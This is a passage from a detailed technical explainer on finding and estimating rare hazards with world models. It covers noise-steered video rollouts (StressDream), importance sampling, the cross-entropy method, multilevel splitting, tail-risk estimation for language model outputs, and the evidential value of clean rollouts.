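where β is a constant. In other words, the program finds the change that would improve the finished video and applies a scaled copy of it to the noise. This is reasonable if each number in the noise mainly affects the corresponding number in the model's compressed version of the video. On the robot model, where the exact gradient does fit in memory, the shortcut raised the score and the exact gradient did not. Seo and colleagues suspect that numerical errors build up over the 50 steps. The case for the shortcut is therefore more experimental than mathematical.

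The simplest alternative is best-of-N sampling, which generates N independent rollouts and keeps the one with the highest score. Each rollout is an unbiased sample from the model, but a small set will usually miss a rare hazard. Classifier guidance steers every denoising step, as the guided traffic generators do, and can produce results the model would not normally generate. StressDream changes only the starting noise.

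### A toy car with known odds

Seo and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car whose behaviour they could calculate. The car drives at 1 metre per second, and every 0.05 seconds its steering command has a 20 per cent chance of acting in reverse. The car fails if it enters a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres. The team trained a small world model on 4,000 random trajectories, then chose 5,000 new starting states, each with an action sequence. They ran the true simulation 10,000 times for each pair, and if the car entered the circle in any run, they labelled the sequence as one that could lead to failure.

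StressDream detected most of the sequences that could fail and raised few false alarms. Single rollouts and best-of-ten sampling often missed failures. Classifier guidance, and StressDream without its penalties, produced many false alarms.

The researchers also scored how far the generated frames lay from the training data. Ordinary rollouts scored 167, StressDream 172, classifier guidance 195 and StressDream without its penalties 697. Removing only the length penalty raised StressDream's score to 206, and removing only the correlation penalty raised it to 187. The frequency penalty made almost no difference in this test.

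However, the labels don't separate rare failures from common ones. A sequence that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 63 per cent chance of being labelled as able to fail, and one that fails half the time is almost certain to get the same label. The test therefore shows that StressDream can find failures, but not whether those failures are likely.

### Tests on driving and robot models

The team fine-tuned Vista on recordings of ordinary driving and collisions. They then tested it on 100 clips covering eight kinds of driving event, such as a pedestrian crossing or another car merging, and 200 clips of collisions. The event really happened in every clip, and each rollout began shortly before it.

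AI evaluators that were not used in the search rated how well each video matched the event. StressDream's videos scored higher than the best of an equal number of random rollouts, though their quality fell slightly in the later steps. In a separate test on five scenes with rare events, 20 steps of StressDream also beat the best of 40 random rollouts. These ratings can't be compared with collision recall, because a video can receive partial credit without showing a crash.

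The robot tests covered six tasks, including stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. The team fine-tuned a world model called Ctrl-World on about 1,000 recordings of successes and failures, then gave it the robot's commands from 100 recordings of failed attempts. People judged whether each rollout showed a failure. Recall rose from 54 per cent without steering to 94 per cent with it. The 95 per cent intervals are roughly 44 to 63 and 88 to 97 per cent, so chance cannot explain the improvement. Even the unsteered figure is far above the original Vista's 9 per cent collision recall, perhaps because Ctrl-World had trained on failures in the same tasks.

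StressDream also showed failures for some recordings in which the robot had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that these are not necessarily false alarms, since a robot can make a risky movement and get lucky, and many of the movements did look risky. That is reasonable, but one recording isn't enough to tell a lucky success from a safe one. Repeating the same commands many times on a real robot could show how often they lead to failure.

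The team then used steered rollouts to improve π0.5, a robot control policy, starting with 40 successful demonstrations of each task. If StressDream could turn a demonstration into a failure, they reduced that demonstration's training weight from 1 to 0.1. They applied the weight both to how often training used the demonstration and to its effect each time, so it counted for about a hundredth as much as one with full weight.

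A policy trained on equally weighted demonstrations succeeded in 39 per cent of real attempts, and the reweighted policy succeeded in 71 per cent. Each policy made 20 attempts at each of the six tasks, so they succeeded about 47 and 85 times out of 120. The difference is too large to be explained by luck in the attempts alone. But how much steering contributed is unclear, because the team did not train a third policy using failures found by random sampling, which might have produced part of the gain.

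### The collision that would not appear

Steering failed in the most informative experiment, where Seo and colleagues ran the same search for collisions on the original Vista, without their fine-tuning on crashes. Even with steering, its videos matched the description of a collision less well than random rollouts from the fine-tuned model. In one scene close to an impact, the other car disappeared.

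StressDream's search produced crashes in the fine-tuned Vista but not in the original, even though the prompt and scoring were the same. This supports the claim that StressDream finds outcomes the model can already produce. If the search could force any picture through the model, it should have produced crashes in the original too. Its success with the fine-tuned model also shows that it wasn't simply too weak. Similarly, steering the robot model made coffee beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one.

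These scenes ended in real collisions, but an engineer using the original Vista could have named the hazard, searched for it with gradients and still found nothing. The method's main limit is that it cannot produce a hazard the model has not learned, though it can compensate for too few rollouts and often for a model that generates the hazard too rarely. *Robust visuomotor policy learning in uncertain world models*, from Carnegie Mellon University, therefore pairs StressDream with a separate detector for situations where the model's predictions are unreliable. Such a detector may not help if the scene before a crash looks like ordinary traffic.

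The original model can probably generate collisions, although Seo and colleagues conclude that they are absent from its distribution. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, unsteered Vista showed some collisions when the rollout began half a second before impact. StressDream's clips began about 2.5 seconds before the event, when Vista may give a collision a much lower probability. Collisions may have been possible in those clips but too hard for the search to find.

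The two versions of Vista also differ in more than their exposure to crashes. The fine-tuned version was trained on footage from the same collections as the test clips, and Seo and colleagues report that the original models produced poorer motion and images in the scenarios they studied. A third version, fine-tuned on the same footage without the crashes, would isolate their effect, as withholding storms did for the weather model.

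A failed search is ambiguous in the robot tests too. StressDream did not make sticky candy spill from an open bag, and the paper presents this as an outcome the model does not support. But in describing the task, the paper states only that the candy is less likely to spill than coffee beans. The movement may have been safe, or the search may have missed a rare spill.

### Typical noise can lead to a one-in-a-billion outcome

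Seo and colleagues call an outcome plausible if the learned model supports it, and they use typical noise to keep the search within such outcomes. However, typical noise does not guarantee that an outcome is plausible in the everyday sense of having a reasonable chance of happening. The typical set contains nearly all the probability, but it also contains many small regions with almost none, and a hazard may lie in one of them.

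Suppose that a collision occurs only if the noise lies more than 6 standard deviations out along one particular direction, which happens in about one in a billion random draws. Adding 6 units in that direction to a typical Vista noise vector with no component along it raises the squared length from 921,600 to 921,636, and the length from 960 to 960.02. The length of random noise normally varies by about 0.7, so the length penalty cannot detect the change. If the direction involves all 921,600 numbers equally, each changes by only 0.006, which the other two penalties would not detect either. Even a shift of 20 units, to a region with a probability below 1 in 10⁸⁸, lengthens the noise by only 0.2.

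Even a short move in the noise can take StressDream to an extremely improbable outcome. By a classical theorem on Gaussian distributions, any set of noise vectors with a total probability of one in a billion lies within a distance of 6 of at least half of all random starting points. That distance is tiny compared with the roughly 1,360 units between two random noise vectors for Vista. StressDream's settings allow gradient steps of up to 1 unit, so 20 steps can easily cover a distance of 6. The search may not find the right direction, but its penalties do not rule out such an outcome. *MIRA* (2025) similarly argues that controlling an image generator's starting noise is not enough to control its images, because tiny changes in the noise can produce very different pictures.

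A long steered rollout can be very improbable even when the noise in every segment is typical. Ctrl-World generates five frames at a time, and StressDream steers these segments one after another. If the search finds a worse outcome with a probability of 1 in 10 in each of six segments, the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million.

The penalties keep the noise within the range that the model can handle, which reduces distorted videos and false alarms, but they set no lower limit on the hazard's probability. A steered video of spilled beans might come from a movement that spills them half the time or once in a billion times. Telling these movements apart requires estimating how often the model generates a spill for each, for example with importance weights for the noise. Without that estimate, a planner that rejects every action with a bad steered outcome will treat both movements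 alike.

Seo and colleagues caution that an outcome that is possible under the model may still be physically impossible, because steering cannot correct a model that gets the physics wrong.

### Prompts, scores and computing time

The user has to name the hazard in advance. A search for spilled beans does not cover a bag that tears or a gripper that crushes the container. The wording of the prompt also matters, and the driving tests needed a separate prompt for each kind of event. The vision-language model must also be able to recognise the hazard. Standard versions of Qwen, the model used, were unreliable at judging motion in traffic, so the team used a version fine-tuned on driving videos, along with a second model that was better at following changes over time. For the robot, the scores were reliable only when the model received all three camera views.

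A search can also raise the score without making the event happen, which is called reward hacking. In image generation, *MIRA* describes oversaturated, high-contrast pictures that score well but look unnatural. Seo and colleagues found large vision-language models less prone to this problem than scoring networks trained for a single task, but not immune. A high score from the model that guided the search is therefore weak evidence that the video shows the hazard, and a person or an independent model should check the video.

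The result also depends on the starting noise, because StressDream improves one random draw rather than searching the whole space. *ORIGEN* (2025) argues that a search with a length penalty can get stuck at a low score that small changes no longer improve. *CARINOX* (2025) reduces this risk in image generation by refining five starting points separately and choosing among the results. Seo and colleagues suggest a similar combination for world models.

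The search is already slow, and using more starting points would make it slower. Generating one Vista video takes one to two minutes on a single H100, a high-end AI processor, and a 20-step search takes about 30 minutes. Comparing ten possible actions in one scene would take five hours, or 25 hours with five starting points for each action. Most of that time is spent generating the videos, so faster world models would shorten the search. At present, the method is suitable for testing actions in advance, but too slow for a car or robot that has to decide within seconds.

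## Can the probability of a rare hazard be estimated without waiting for it?

A steered rollout can show that a robot's movement may spill coffee beans, but not how often the world model would produce the spill. Estimating that rate to within 10 per cent by counting would require waiting for about 100 spills. Importance sampling avoids most of the wait. The analyst makes hazards more common, records how much more likely each future has become, and corrects for this in the count.

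### Correcting a biased sample

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, and a fifth of those rollouts end in a collision. The collision rate is 1 in 5,000, and estimating it to within 10 per cent by counting collisions takes about 500,000 rollouts. The analyst can instead change the simulator so that the pedestrian steps out half the time. This makes rollouts in which the pedestrian steps out 500 times as common as they should be, so each collision counts as 1/500. About 100 of 1,000 altered rollouts end in a collision, and the estimate is 100 × (1/500) / 1,000, or 1 in 5,000.

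In general, let p(x) be the probability of a future x under the original model, and let h(x) be 1 if x contains the hazard and 0 if it does not. The analyst draws futures from a different distribution q(x), called the proposal distribution. The hazard rate μ is

μ = Σ p(x) · h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

The second sum is an average over draws from the proposal. The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, and the estimate from N draws is

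μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure is μ. The proposal can be almost anything, as long as it gives some probability to every hazard the original model can produce. If it gives a hazard no probability, that hazard never enters the sum, and the estimate is too low on average.

The best proposal is

q*(x) = p(x) · h(x) / μ,

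which produces only hazards, in their original proportions. Every weight then equals μ, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Unfortunately, the formula contains μ, the number the analyst wants to find. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, call this scheme "de facto impossible" for that reason. Practical methods look for a proposal that comes close to it.

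Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Flow to Rare Events*, derive the same ideal distribution but replace h(x), which jumps from 0 to 1, with a risk score that rises smoothly as the time to collision shrinks. A network can learn the resulting distribution from ordinary driving, without needing a collection of recorded crashes. They used a normalizing flow, a generative model that can calculate the exact probability of its own samples, because that probability is needed to compute the weights. In simulations of one car following another, the method needed 86.1 per cent fewer tests than ordinary sampling.

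### The tail of a normal distribution

If a hazard is defined as a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) exceeding 4, its probability is 3.17 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10 per cent.

Now draw from a normal distribution centred on 4, with the same spread. About half of the draws are hazards. The weight of a draw x is

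w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8−4x),

so a draw of 4 counts as about 1/3,000 and a draw of 5 as about 1/163,000. Draws near zero have enormous weights, but they are not hazards and contribute nothing. The number of draws needed depends on how much w(x) · h(x) varies. Its mean square is e¹⁶ · P(Z > 8), where Z is the standard normal variable, and this is 5.5 times μ². The variance per draw is therefore 4.5 times μ². Dividing 4.5 by 0.1² gives about 450 draws, one seven-thousandth of the number for ordinary sampling.

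Making the hazard even more frequent does not necessarily help. If the proposal is centred on 8, more than 99.99 per cent of its draws are hazards, but reaching a relative error of 10 per cent takes 1.1 million draws. Most of the hazard's true probability lies just above 4, where this proposal rarely goes, and the few draws that land there have far larger weights than the rest. A good proposal has to produce hazards in roughly the right proportions. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes importance sampling as a "double-edged sword" because a badly chosen proposal can do worse than ordinary sampling.

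### Learning a proposal in rounds

In the normal example we knew where the hazard was. The cross-entropy method tries to find a suitable proposal when we do not. It requires a continuous measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision, and a family of candidate distributions. It then works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of futures from the current proposal.
2. Select the most dangerous tenth, even if none of them is a hazard.
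3. Choose the member of the family that best fits the selected futures, with each one weighted by p(x)/q(x).
4. Repeat until the selected futures are hazards.

In the normal example, the method starts with the original distribution and moves only its centre. Ignoring sampling error, the top tenth of the first batch lies above 1.3 and has a mean of 1.8, which becomes the new centre. The second round moves the centre to 3.3. In the third round, more than a tenth of the draws exceed 4, so the method keeps all the hazards and settles on a centre of 4.2. Without the weights in step 3, the centre would keep moving outwards.

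O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to a simulated highway. They trained an ensemble of networks to imitate drivers in recorded traffic, and used the differences between the networks to represent the range of human driving. Each simulation sampled driver parameters and the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. The simulator rendered camera images, so the tests covered the car's perception as well as its control. The method needed no access to the driving software's code.

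The learned proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues also claim that testing is 10 to 300 times faster per processor than in the real world, but this figure includes the speed of the simulator. Unlike an adversarial search that only looks for crashes, the method ranks failures by their probability in normal traffic, which helps engineers decide what to repair first.

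A factor of 20 is far below the 7,000 in the normal-distribution example. The gain grows as the event gets rarer, so the choice of events may explain part of the difference. The number of variables probably explains another part. O'Kelly and colleagues report that importance sampling becomes numerically unstable when there are many variables, and that they restricted the search to limit this instability.

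### Why the weights collapse

The starting noise of a video model seems a convenient place to apply importance sampling. The probability of a finished video is hard to calculate, but the noise comes from a standard normal distribution, so its importance weights are easy to compute. Vista, the driving model discussed earlier, uses 921,600 noise values. An analyst could shift the mean of every value by 0.01, a change too small to notice in any one of them.

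The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample share, which is the squared mean of the weights divided by their mean square. For a shift δ of normal noise it equals

e^(−‖δ‖²),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. Here ‖δ‖² is 921,600 × 0.0001, or about 92, so the share is e^(−92), or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁰. For estimating an ordinary average, any feasible number of shifted rollouts is worthless.

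However, a hazard estimate uses only the weights of the draws that contain the hazard. In the normal example, the effective share is also tiny, e^(−16) or about 1 in 9 million, but 450 draws are enough. The number of draws needed depends on whether the shift lies along the direction that decides the event.

Shifting every Vista value by 0.01 gives a shift with a total length of 9.6. Suppose a collision occurs whenever the noise lies more than 9.6 standard deviations out in exactly that direction, which has a probability of about 4 in 10²². About 1,100 shifted rollouts would then estimate this probability to within 10 per cent. If the collision depends instead on a direction at right angles to the shift, the shift doesn't make the collision more common, and it multiplies the mean square in the calculation by e⁹².

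A steering search such as StressDream might find a useful direction. But the noise values that produce a collision probably don't form a region with one flat edge, so other directions may lead to other collisions. A proposal built around one direction would rarely produce the collisions that lie in the others.

Long rollouts have the same problem even if each step involves few variables, because a rollout's weight is the product of its step weights. If the steps are independent and the variance of each step's weight is a tenth of its squared mean, the effective share after 50 steps is 1/1.1⁵⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

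### Changing one driver at a time

Ordinary sampling copes well with many variables but badly with rare events, and the reverse is true of importance sampling. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) combines the two. It applies importance sampling only to the few variables that are critical to a crash and draws the rest from their natural distribution. These other variables have the same probability under the natural and altered distributions, so their probabilities cancel out of the importance weight.

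In traffic, usually only a few variables are critical. According to Feng and colleagues, 91.5 per cent of fatal injuries in American traffic crashes in 2018 occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles. Their highway simulation selects one of 33 manoeuvres for each surrounding vehicle every second, either one of 31 levels of acceleration or a lane change to the left or right. At most moments, it uses natural probabilities taken from recordings of driving in Michigan. When the situation becomes critical, it identifies the most threatening vehicle and raises the probability of that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres.

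To judge which manoeuvres are dangerous, the program has to predict how the tested car would respond. It has no access to the car's software, so it uses a simpler driving model, called a surrogate, in the car's place. Feng and colleagues report that testing in the altered traffic measured accident rates as accurately as testing in natural traffic, and was faster by "multiple orders of magnitude".

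In 2023 the Michigan group replaced the designed proposal with a learned one. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding vehicle should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. The reward is zero unless there is a crash, and after a crash it is

−w(x) · w_b(x),

where w is the weight under the proposal being trained and w_b is the weight under the fixed proposal that generates the training data. Maximising the average reward minimises the variance of the estimate. To counter the curse of rarity, the method deletes uncritical moments and joins up the remaining ones. In one experiment this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps.

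The basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. Reaching the chosen precision took 190 million tests with natural traffic and an average of 91,000 with the learned traffic, or 2,100 times fewer. At a simulated roundabout, the number fell by a similar factor, from 8.9 million to 3,760. The group also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. Across all its experiments, the group claims a gain of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

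An altered simulator saves less testing than its crash rate suggests. In the highway study, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the learned traffic as in natural traffic (3.2 per 1,000 tests instead of 1.6 per 10 million), but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100. The learned traffic needed about 290 crashes to reach the required precision, compared with about 30 in natural traffic, because some of its crashes had much larger weights than others.

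Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the altered traffic gives the same average result as their simulation of natural traffic. If that simulation misrepresents how people drive, the method will reproduce the wrong crash rate.

### The same method for robots

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, extended this work to robots. Their world model does not generate a future. It is a small network that looks at the situation and returns a score for the risk that the robot will fail. The score only ranks situations and is not a probability, but a ranking is enough to build a proposal:

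q(s) = (1 − ε) · κ(s) / Σ κ(s′) + ε / |S|.

Here s is one of |S| candidate situations, κ(s) is a number that rises with the risk score, and ε is the share of tests that the program selects at random. Because the program has the exact value of q(s), it can calculate the weights even when the risk scores are wrong. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

One test used Go2, a four-legged robot, walking over simulated terrain. Its original control policy failed at a rate of 3.58 in 10,000, so estimating that rate with a 10 per cent error by simply counting failures would take about 280,000 trials. He and colleagues measured it with importance weights instead. They also used the risk scores to collect training data on difficult terrain. After six rounds of training and some tuning of when the robot should switch to the new policy, the failure rate was 1.47 in 10,000.

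He and colleagues then tried the method on a real robot arm that picks up and moves a banana. The weighted failure rate was 11.2 per cent for the original policy and 3.7 per cent for the improved system. Each figure comes from 50 weighted trials with an effective sample size of 12.4, which means they carried about as much information as a dozen unweighted trials. The effective sample size is a rough guide, since the precision of a failure rate depends mainly on the weights of the failures, but He and colleagues also call these estimates imprecise. Physical tests seldom allow enough trials for uneven weights to average out.

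### A confident underestimate

The most dangerous failure of importance sampling does not show up in the error bars. Suppose the normal example has a second hazard, a value below −3.5. It is more likely than the first, with a probability of 23 in 100,000, and raises the total probability to 26 in 100,000. An analyst who knows only about the first hazard again takes 450 draws from a normal distribution centred on 4.

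The result will be close to 3 in 100,000, about an eighth of the true rate. The observed weights will look well behaved, and the calculated error will be about 10 per cent. A draw below −3.5 occurs in about one such experiment in 70 billion. Its weight would be at least 3.6 billion, so the estimated probability in that experiment would exceed 8 million. The estimate is still unbiased, because this huge overestimate balances the underestimates in all the other experiments, but nobody will ever run enough experiments to benefit from that.

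Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this example in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. If the proposal misses one part of the hazard region, the estimate settles near the probability of the other part, and the measured error does not reveal the omission. They argue that the cross-entropy method carries this risk whenever its family of distributions is too simple to cover every kind of hazard. For example, a single normal distribution cannot have peaks at both 4 and −3.5.

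Tests of driving software have shown the same effect. When Feng and colleagues trained the network in their 2023 study on data from its own changing proposal, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished proposal underestimated the crash rate. Keeping the data-generating proposal fixed solved the problem, although an engineer who judged progress by the number of crashes would have preferred the faulty version.

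A poor surrogate can also make the estimated crash rate too low. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, point out that the 2021 method rarely tests situations that are dangerous for the tested car but safe for the surrogate, so it may miss weaknesses that the surrogate lacks. They combine several surrogates to cover more kinds of weakness, and adjust the mixture as results from the tested car come in. This was more efficient than the 2021 method in simulated overtaking, but it still cannot cover a weakness that none of the surrogates shares.

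As a partial safeguard, most current methods keep some of the original distribution in the proposal. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test that draws the threatening vehicle's manoeuvres from a weighted average of the natural driving distribution and one that favours dangerous manoeuvres. The natural driving component protects against errors in the surrogate. The ε in the robot proposal has the same purpose.

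Suppose the analyst in the two-hazard example takes a tenth of the draws from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, which prevents a single draw from producing an absurd result. But the overlooked hazard turns up only once in about 43,000 draws, so the chance of seeing it in 450 is about 1 per cent. For a hazard that the proposal does not favour, the analyst must again rely on the rule of three, and the 45 ordinary draws can show only that its rate is below about 6 per cent.

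### An upper bound instead of an estimate

If we know about both hazards in the two-hazard example, the proposal should draw half of its values from a normal distribution centred on 4 and half from one centred on −3.5. About 680 draws then estimate the total probability to within 10 per cent. Arief and colleagues call these centres dominating points, which are roughly the most probable points in each separate part of the hazard region. They prove that, for normally distributed inputs, a proposal with a component at every dominating point stays efficient as the hazard gets rarer.

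When the tested system is a black box, nobody knows where all the dominating points are. Arief and colleagues therefore estimate a number that is unlikely to be lower than the true rate, rather than the rate itself. In the first of two stages, they train a neural network on a batch of simulations to separate hazardous inputs from safe ones, then enlarge the region labelled hazardous until everything outside it is provably safe. In the second stage, they find the dominating points of this enlarged region and estimate its probability by importance sampling.

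The enlarged region contains every hazard, so its probability is an upper bound on the hazard rate, apart from a controlled sampling error. The bound is close to the true rate if the network has learned the boundary well, and loose but still valid if it hasn't. For a safety decision, an overestimate is much better than an underestimate that looks precise.

The proof of safety assumes that increasing any input never turns a hazard into a safe outcome, a property Arief and colleagues call orthogonal monotonicity. If a test is safe at a given speed and braking delay, then every test with a lower speed and a shorter delay is also safe. A few safe results can therefore rule out hazards across a large region of inputs.

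Many hazards do not have this shape. A pedestrian may cross safely ahead of the car or behind it, so neither an earlier nor a later start is always safer. The method also requires the inputs to have a known distribution with light tails, such as a normal distribution. The noise of a diffusion model meets this requirement, but there is no reason to expect that increasing any one of Vista's 921,600 noise values always makes a collision more likely.

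### Splitting

Multilevel splitting, from another family of methods, does not need a formula for the proposal. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. Suppose a collision occurs in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts, and an analyst can define five levels of danger, the last of which is the collision itself. One rollout in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of the rollouts at each level reaches the next. The analyst runs a batch of rollouts, discards those that do not reach the first level, and makes ten copies of each of the rest. The copies continue from where the original reached that level, with fresh random numbers, and the analyst repeats the process at the next level.

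The estimate is the product of the observed shares, here 0.1⁵. If the copies behave like independent draws, about 4,500 rollouts at each level, or 22,500 in total, give a relative error of 10 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million rollouts for the same error. The method does not calculate a weight for each noise value, so the number of noise values does not by itself cause a collapse. It needs a simulator that adds new randomness as it runs, because otherwise all the copies would end the same way.

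Splitting also depends on a good measure of progress. The distance to the car ahead works if the gap closes gradually, but not if a child runs out from behind a van. The rollouts in which this is about to happen look no more dangerous than the others, so the analyst may discard them. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting, like the cross-entropy method, can then give an underestimate without any sign of trouble.

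*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) shows both the problem and a promising solution for heat waves. The researchers used PlaSim, a physics-based climate model simple enough to run for 50,000 simulated summers, to establish a reliable reference for the frequency of extreme seven-day heat waves in France and the American Midwest. They then tried to reproduce that frequency with only 400 simulations.

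Counting heat waves in 400 ordinary simulations gave accurate results for events that recur about every 50 years. Standard splitting used the current temperature as its measure of progress and failed for events rarer than about once in 100 years. Its curve levelled off, falsely suggesting that heat waves could not get hotter. The current temperature is a poor predictor of a heat wave several weeks away, so the method had discarded many of the simulations that would have led to one.

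Lancelin and colleagues chose which simulations to copy by using forecasts rather than the current temperature. At each splitting point, a fast neural network trained on 100 years of PlaSim data predicted how hot each simulation would be on the target date, and the method copied those with the hottest forecasts. With 400 simulations, the results were accurate for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, the limit of the reference data. For once-in-10,000-year events, the method was generally more than 100 times as efficient as direct simulation. For the variance of the estimates for France, however, the gain peaked at 25 times and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

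When the researchers ran the same neural network alone for 50,000 simulated summers, it produced heat waves at the wrong frequencies, even for events that recur every few decades. A learned model can therefore be a good guide to which simulations to continue even when its own probabilities are poor. The final probabilities came from the physics-based model's simulations, so the network's errors made the method less efficient but did not bias the result.

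Driving engineers could divide the work in the same way, using a learned world model to find promising situations and a slower simulator that they trust more to estimate the probabilities. Such a simulator is harder to find for traffic than for weather because it has to include human behaviour. Even for weather, Lancelin and colleagues do not claim that PlaSim's heat waves are as frequent as real ones.

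### Language models as their own target

The driving estimates above are all of the model rate, which may differ from the real rate. It is easier to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular question, because the hazard is the model's own output and not an outside event that the model has to simulate. An estimate of the model rate is then also an estimate of the real rate, as long as the deployed model samples its answers with the same settings and the developers can recognise a harmful answer.

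The weights are also easy to calculate. A language model generates text one token at a time and gives the probability of each, and the probability of an answer is the product. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a modified copy of the tested model as the proposal, one that gives harmful answers more often. A second model judges each answer x. For a question c and k sampled answers, the estimate is

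(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)] · h(xᵢ),

where p is the tested model and q the modified one. They choose the strength of the modification with a version of the cross-entropy method, and they mix in some of the original model so that every answer it could give remains possible.

The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The check is weakest for probabilities that low, because the brute-force estimates came from 10,000 samples per question. An answer that rare appears only once on average in 10,000 samples, so its brute-force estimate is also very uncertain.

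Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoided this difficulty by choosing more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. Their proposal is also an altered version of the tested model, but training it requires no examples of the rare event. The weights are again the main obstacle, because small differences in the probability of each token multiply over a long answer, and training that makes the event more frequent tends to concentrate on a few easily found versions of it. The training procedure therefore monitors the effective sample size and holds the proposal closer to the original model when the weights become too uneven.

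For one group of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training the proposal is counted. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by the error that 95 per cent of repeated estimates stay within. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. An event with a true probability of 1 in 100 million might therefore be estimated at anywhere between 1 in 1.6 billion and 1 in 6 million. This is crude, but it is enough to distinguish such an event from one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which 128 ordinary samples could not do.

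World models that generate the future as a series of tokens could use the same estimators, since they also give a probability for each token. But a video contains far more tokens than a typical answer, which makes the weights harder to control.

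## When is a clean rollout evidence that the real hazard is unlikely?

Importance sampling and splitting estimate the model rate. Suppose an accurate estimate for some action is close to zero. Whether this is evidence that the real hazard is unlikely depends on what the model simulates in situations where the hazard is real.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that it is no reason at all:

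1. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false.
2. This world model cannot show the hazard, so its rollouts are clean whether the real hazard is likely or not.
3. Clean rollouts are therefore no evidence that the real hazard is unlikely.

The first premise is a standard principle of statistical reasoning. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which for a clean rollout is

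P(clean rollout | no hazard) / P(clean rollout | hazard).

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the hazard unchanged, and a ratio of 10 divides them by 10. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who uses this ratio in his work on absent evidence, gives fishing as one example of how a method of observation can select what we see. A net with wide holes catches only large fish, whether or not the lake contains small ones.

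The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its second premise. That premise is true if, for example, the hazard is a spill and the simulator cannot represent liquids. It is false if the simulator can show the hazard and does so more often when the hazard is real.

Both conditions matter, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains for tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a language model. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial produces harm if the system is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. After n independent trials without harm, the ratio in favour of safety is

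[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]^n.

If q₁ and q₀ are equal, the ratio is 1 for any n, even if both are as high as 0.9. A world model that inserted collisions at random would be as uninformative as one that never showed any.

Nobody can calculate the ratio without knowing q₁. This may explain some of the appeal of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." According to Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Sober takes the slogan to mean that absence is usually weak evidence. Strevens instead proposes that absence is usually not *objective* evidence, because objective evidence needs likelihoods with an objective basis. By that standard, clean rollouts from an untested model are poor evidence even if the model is excellent, because its chance of showing a real hazard is a matter of opinion.

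Kaur proposes measuring q₁ on a positive control, a system known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that AI developers routinely build such systems but almost never report the rate. For a driving world model, recordings of real crashes can serve as the control.

### What one clean rollout is worth

The Wisconsin study of dashcam accidents provides both rates, for scenes half a second before impact and for uneventful clips from the same collection. Vista produces a clean rollout with probability 0.98 in an uneventful scene and 0.91 in a scene about to end in a crash, a ratio of about 1.08. For the retrained neutral model, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.14, a ratio of about 6.6.

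To see what these ratios do, take a scene with a 1 per cent chance of a collision. After a clean rollout from Vista, the chance is

(0.01 × 0.91) / (0.01 × 0.91 + 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.93 per cent.

After a clean rollout from the neutral model, the probability of a real collision is 0.15 per cent. The table also gives the effect of a rollout that shows a collision.

| Model | Clean rollout favours safety by | Chance of collision afterwards | Collision in rollout favours hazard by | Chance of collision afterwards |
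|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 1.08 | 0.93% | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| GEM | 1.11 | 0.90% | 6 | 5.7% |
| Neutral model | 6.6 | 0.15% | 10.8 | 9.8% |

The sceptic is therefore nearly right about Vista but wrong about the neutral model. The data do not establish that Vista's clean rollouts are evidence of safety. Vista showed nine collisions in 100 crash scenes and one in 50 uneventful scenes. If it were equally likely to show a collision in both kinds of scene, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten. For the neutral model, combining the ends of the 95 per cent intervals for the two rates gives a ratio between about 4 and 11, so its clean rollouts are evidence of safety in scenes like these.

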